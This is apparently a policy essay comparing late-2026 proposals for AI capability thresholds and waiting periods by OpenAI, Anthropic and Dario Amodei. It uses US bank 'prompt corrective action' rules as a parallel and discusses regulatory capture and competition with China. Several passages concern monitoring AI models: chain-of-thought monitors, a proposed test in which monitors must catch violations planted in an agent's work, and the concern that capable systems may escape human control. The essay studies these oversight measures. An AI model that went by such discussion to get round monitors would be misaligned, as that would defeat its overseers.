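Karnofsky argues that developers should adopt rough tripwires early and revise them often. A company that tries out a threshold soon learns whether its tests work, which years of study might not reveal. But Engin and Hand warn that changing thresholds too often leaves companies unsure what the rules are. Frequent revision also makes it easier to move a threshold just as a model approaches it. There is no sign that Anthropic replaced its 2025 policy to avoid the upper threshold, but nobody outside the company could have stopped it from doing so.

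A regulator could keep most of the benefit by revising thresholds on fixed dates, perhaps once a year, and allowing only stricter changes between those dates. A threshold that proved too strict would stay in force for up to a year, but companies could plan for it, and nobody could relax it the week before a launch.

### A test from banking

Bank supervisors have worked under compulsory thresholds for more than 30 years. In the 1980s, American supervisors let many failing savings institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover, which made the eventual losses larger. In 1991 Congress responded with *prompt corrective action*, a set of rules that oblige supervisors to act when a bank's capital falls below set levels. (Capital is roughly what a bank would have left after paying everything it owes.) The main steps are:

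| Trigger | What must follow |
|---|---|
| Total capital below 8% of risk-weighted assets | The bank submits a plan to restore its capital and limits its growth |
| Total capital below 6% of risk-weighted assets | The supervisor imposes further measures, such as making the bank raise capital or merge |
| Tangible equity at or below 2% of total assets | The supervisor generally has to close the bank or take control of it within 90 days |

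In June 2011, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed how these rules had worked during the financial crisis. More than 300 banks had failed since 2007, at an estimated cost of almost $60 billion to the fund that insures deposits. Most banks that crossed a capital trigger failed anyway. Relative to their size, those failures cost the fund about as much as failures of banks that hadn't gone through the process.

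GAO's main explanation was that capital is a lagging indicator. A bank's loans, earnings or management usually go wrong first, and its capital falls only once it records the losses. By then the bank may be unable to recover, whatever the supervisor does. GAO found that other measures, including earnings and liquidity, helped predict failures, and it recommended that regulators consider triggers that don't depend on capital.

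Silicon Valley Bank's collapse in March 2023 followed a similar pattern. The bank's reported capital put it in the healthiest category, but depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day, and regulators closed it the next morning.

Supervisors told GAO that the rules had still been useful, because they led to more orderly closures and gave banks a reason to raise capital before they reached a trigger. A bank that raised capital in time would not appear among the failures, so GAO's comparison probably understates the benefit. The crisis was also unusually severe, which would have made any set of rules less effective.

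The parallel with AI is closest for thresholds based on incidents or past progress. OpenAI's lagging indicator for self-improvement is one of these. Making the response to it compulsory, as Congress did for banks, wouldn't make the warning come earlier.

GAO also found that supervisors had often noticed problems well before a bank failed but had responded inconsistently. This matters for the current plans to place evaluators inside AI companies, because Amodei models those plans on bank supervision, according to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site. Evaluators are of limited use if nobody has to act on their findings for months.

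### The proposals of November 2026

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits that none of them would cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Each limit would have a milestone, set in advance, that developers had to reach before going further. His example, which OpenAI published, was a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought.

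Pachocki favors acting early because progress could speed up abruptly. OpenAI's models suddenly began to solve open mathematical problems, and he thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research "as soon as 2027". He expects AI to help with safety research too, but probably not enough for it to keep up. His argument relies on an analogy with mathematics, where answers are much easier to check than in machine learning, and he acknowledges that machine learning depends more on experiments. Still, if he is right, waiting would leave very little time to act.

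Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, turned this into two principles. One limits how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, though the limit could rise as safety techniques and human capabilities improve. The other requires developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. They argue in the post that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if people couldn't understand it. OpenAI would make the first capability threshold depend on monitoring, because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable.

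Amodei, who had published his own proposal a few hours earlier, wants a law. Lifland (2026) quotes the proposal's main provisions in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they start training a frontier model, start using one internally or release one. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and the government could block any training run, internal use or release that posed an unacceptable risk. For an initial 60 to 90 days, companies could not use a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models, and a qualified agency could extend this period substantially. Diario TI adds that safety work would be exempt and that the law would apply only to frontier companies.

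The last of Amodei's five principles would block models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. A qualified agency would set the thresholds.

Anthropic has already introduced a shorter wait, in which it won't use a model that advances the frontier for research on the capabilities of later models until 14 days after training it. It has also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.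 Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work, according to Diario TI, and the company has fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Amodei presents these steps as experiments, so Anthropic could drop them without breaking a promise.

The three schemes compare as follows:

| | OpenAI's shared limits | Amodei's proposed law | Anthropic's current practice |
|---|---|---|---|
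| What is measured | Perplexity and other evaluations | Capability | Whether a new model advances the frontier |
| Value | Not stated | 60 to 90 days for the wait; none for the thresholds | 14 days |
| Who judges | Not stated; developers would agree on the standards | A government agency | Anthropic |
| What must follow | No further progress until monitoring reaches a milestone | A wait, or a block until safeguards improve | A wait |

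Both companies want developers to show better safeguards before they pass a threshold, and neither proposes to stop development. Amodei describes a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, because AI has great benefits, and because he believes companies can build it safely. thezvi would like him to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country. His answer would show how much his objection depends on competition with authoritarian states. If he would still object, the disagreement is about whether AI can be built safely and what would be lost by delaying it, and an agreement with China wouldn't resolve it.

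### How much time a waiting period buys

A waiting period slows research only to the extent that the new model would have sped it up. Suppose a new model would let a company do research twice as fast as its predecessor does. During a 75-day wait, the company keeps using the old model and completes work that would have taken 37.5 days with the new one, so it loses 37.5 days. If the new model sped up research by only 10 percent, the company would lose about a week.

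The rule is attractive because the wait is a small burden while AI contributes little to research and a larger one as its contribution grows, without anyone having to reset the threshold. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running away.

Lifland, who works on AI forecasts at the AI Futures Project, has estimated the effects with a model of AI progress:

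| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days' wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians of very wide distributions, and they assume that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model. The proposal covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities. A company could therefore avoid the wait by making several small upgrades, just as an agent can split a large refund into small ones. An agency could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed its wait.

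Lifland's model estimates that the six-week delay in pretraining sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. He thinks this is a slight underestimate, but it is a reason not to judge a delay by its length. The delay could still be useful, since its stated purposes are better security and alignment, and six weeks might be enough to make a model's weights considerably harder to steal.

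The proposals also fall short of what Amodei himself has said is needed. In September he wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well. Lifland estimates that the waiting period would provide two to five months. The agency would have to provide the rest, either by lengthening the wait or by blocking models at the capability thresholds.

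Lifland thinks even a year or two is too little, and that making the risk very small would take many years. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing its lead. He would also rather cap the computation that companies use for AI research than rely on Amodei's capability thresholds. A cap doesn't require anyone to decide whether safeguards are good enough, though it would have to tighten as research became more efficient.

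### Limits without values or a verifier

OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respect it, or what would happen if a developer didn't. Diario TI reports this criticism from The Next Web, another technology site. Amodei's essay doesn't give values for its capability thresholds either.

Leaving out the numbers is defensible at this stage, because a number chosen by one company would suit that company, and Amodei at least names the kind of body that would choose it. But a shared limit works as a precaution only if developers agree on it before their models reach it. OpenAI's recent model is already close to the range of log-perplexity where Pachocki expects new abilities. He wants developers to have shared norms for evaluating models in that range by the time anyone first uses one.

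The monitoring milestone also needs a number, because "a successor to chain-of-thought monitors" specifies a type of tool but not how well it must work. Developers could require a monitor to catch, say, 95 percent of violations that outside experts plant in an agent's work, with fewer than one false alarm in a thousand runs. They would still argue about the figures, but an outsider could tell whether a monitor met them.

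Amodei's scheme addresses verification more fully, because it includes licensed testers and evaluators with access similar to an employee's. thezvi supports both ideas but doubts they have "teeth" yet. He thinks a company could easily game a required risk report if it wanted to, and he points out that Anthropic already wrote a compliance framework for California's law alongside its own scaling policy. He adds that companies have not given the embedded evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

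Lifland accepts that regulators would have to make contested judgements about which models to block, since nobody can yet measure the risks well. He would still give the government that power, because he thinks this is better than relying on companies to weigh the public's risks against their own profits.

### Regulators captured by incumbents

*Regulatory capture* occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has since 2025 accused Anthropic of seeking it. In August 2026 he attacked an earlier plan for a body that would test models before release as "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American vehicle-licensing offices known for their queues. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes his prediction that models would wait in line for tests while China went ahead.

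Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, made a related objection to the November essay. He argued that only the largest companies can afford the lawyers such rules require, so those companies would write the rules and keep others out. He also complained that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but never how to align the officials who could shut it down.

Amodei acknowledged in September that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture. Parts of his proposal reduce the danger of capture. Smaller companies would be exempt, states could pass stricter laws, and compliance wouldn't protect a company from being sued. He also wants officials to follow a defined administrative process when they decide to block a model, so that they can't do it arbitrarily or in secret.

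The exemption helps a small company only until it reaches the frontier, where it would face the full cost of compliance just as it began to compete with the incumbents. The burden would then depend largely on how long the tests took. A legal deadline for the agency would address the queue Sacks describes, but the law would also have to specify what happens when the agency misses it. If the model may then proceed, an agency too short-staffed to meet the deadline provides no protection. If the model has to wait, the queue remains.

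Some critics suspect Anthropic of wanting too little regulation. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Diario TI, argued that the company's lobbying points toward minimal oversight, whatever its essays propose. A draft bill from Anthropic that became known in October would have overridden state laws, whereas the November essay says a federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed. Regulatory capture can produce strict rules or weak ones, since a dominant company may benefit from rules that burden its rivals or from weak federal rules that override stricter state ones.

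### Companies and countries that carry on

Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI's pause in September had "a real competitive cost" and that the company increasingly makes safety decisions without knowing whether others follow comparable standards. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was preparing to delay its next model. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

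Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay. One day's price change is poor evidence of the delay's cost, since the company had other news and investors may have expected worse.

A shared rule removes most of the competitive disadvantage of pausing among the companies it covers. An older proposal, *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), would have had every participating developer pause the relevant research whenever one developer's model failed a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, and resume only after meeting certain safety thresholds. That would prevent a competitor from overtaking the company that reported the problem. But one failed test could then halt a whole industry, so a false alarm would do far more damage.

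American rules don't bind Chinese developers. Amodei puts the American lead over them at six to 12 months at most in most cases. A waiting period that set only American companies back two months would use up a sixth to a third of that lead. Amodei would offset this loss with tighter controls on chip exports and on Chinese access to data centres abroad. thezvi thinks the lead is more secure than Amodei does, and that it allows for reasonable precautions.

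Lifland concludes from the same figures that a domestic slowdown can't be enough. If safety requires years and the lead is a few months, the extra time has to come from an agreement with China. Early reactions were discouraging. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's September call to slow down, and that China's state-owned *Global Times* described it as an attempt "to curb China's AI development".

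The two governments have since agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes in his November essay. Such reports come after something has gone wrong, so the channel supports late action more than early action. It could still give each country more evidence if they learned from each other's accidents as well as their own.
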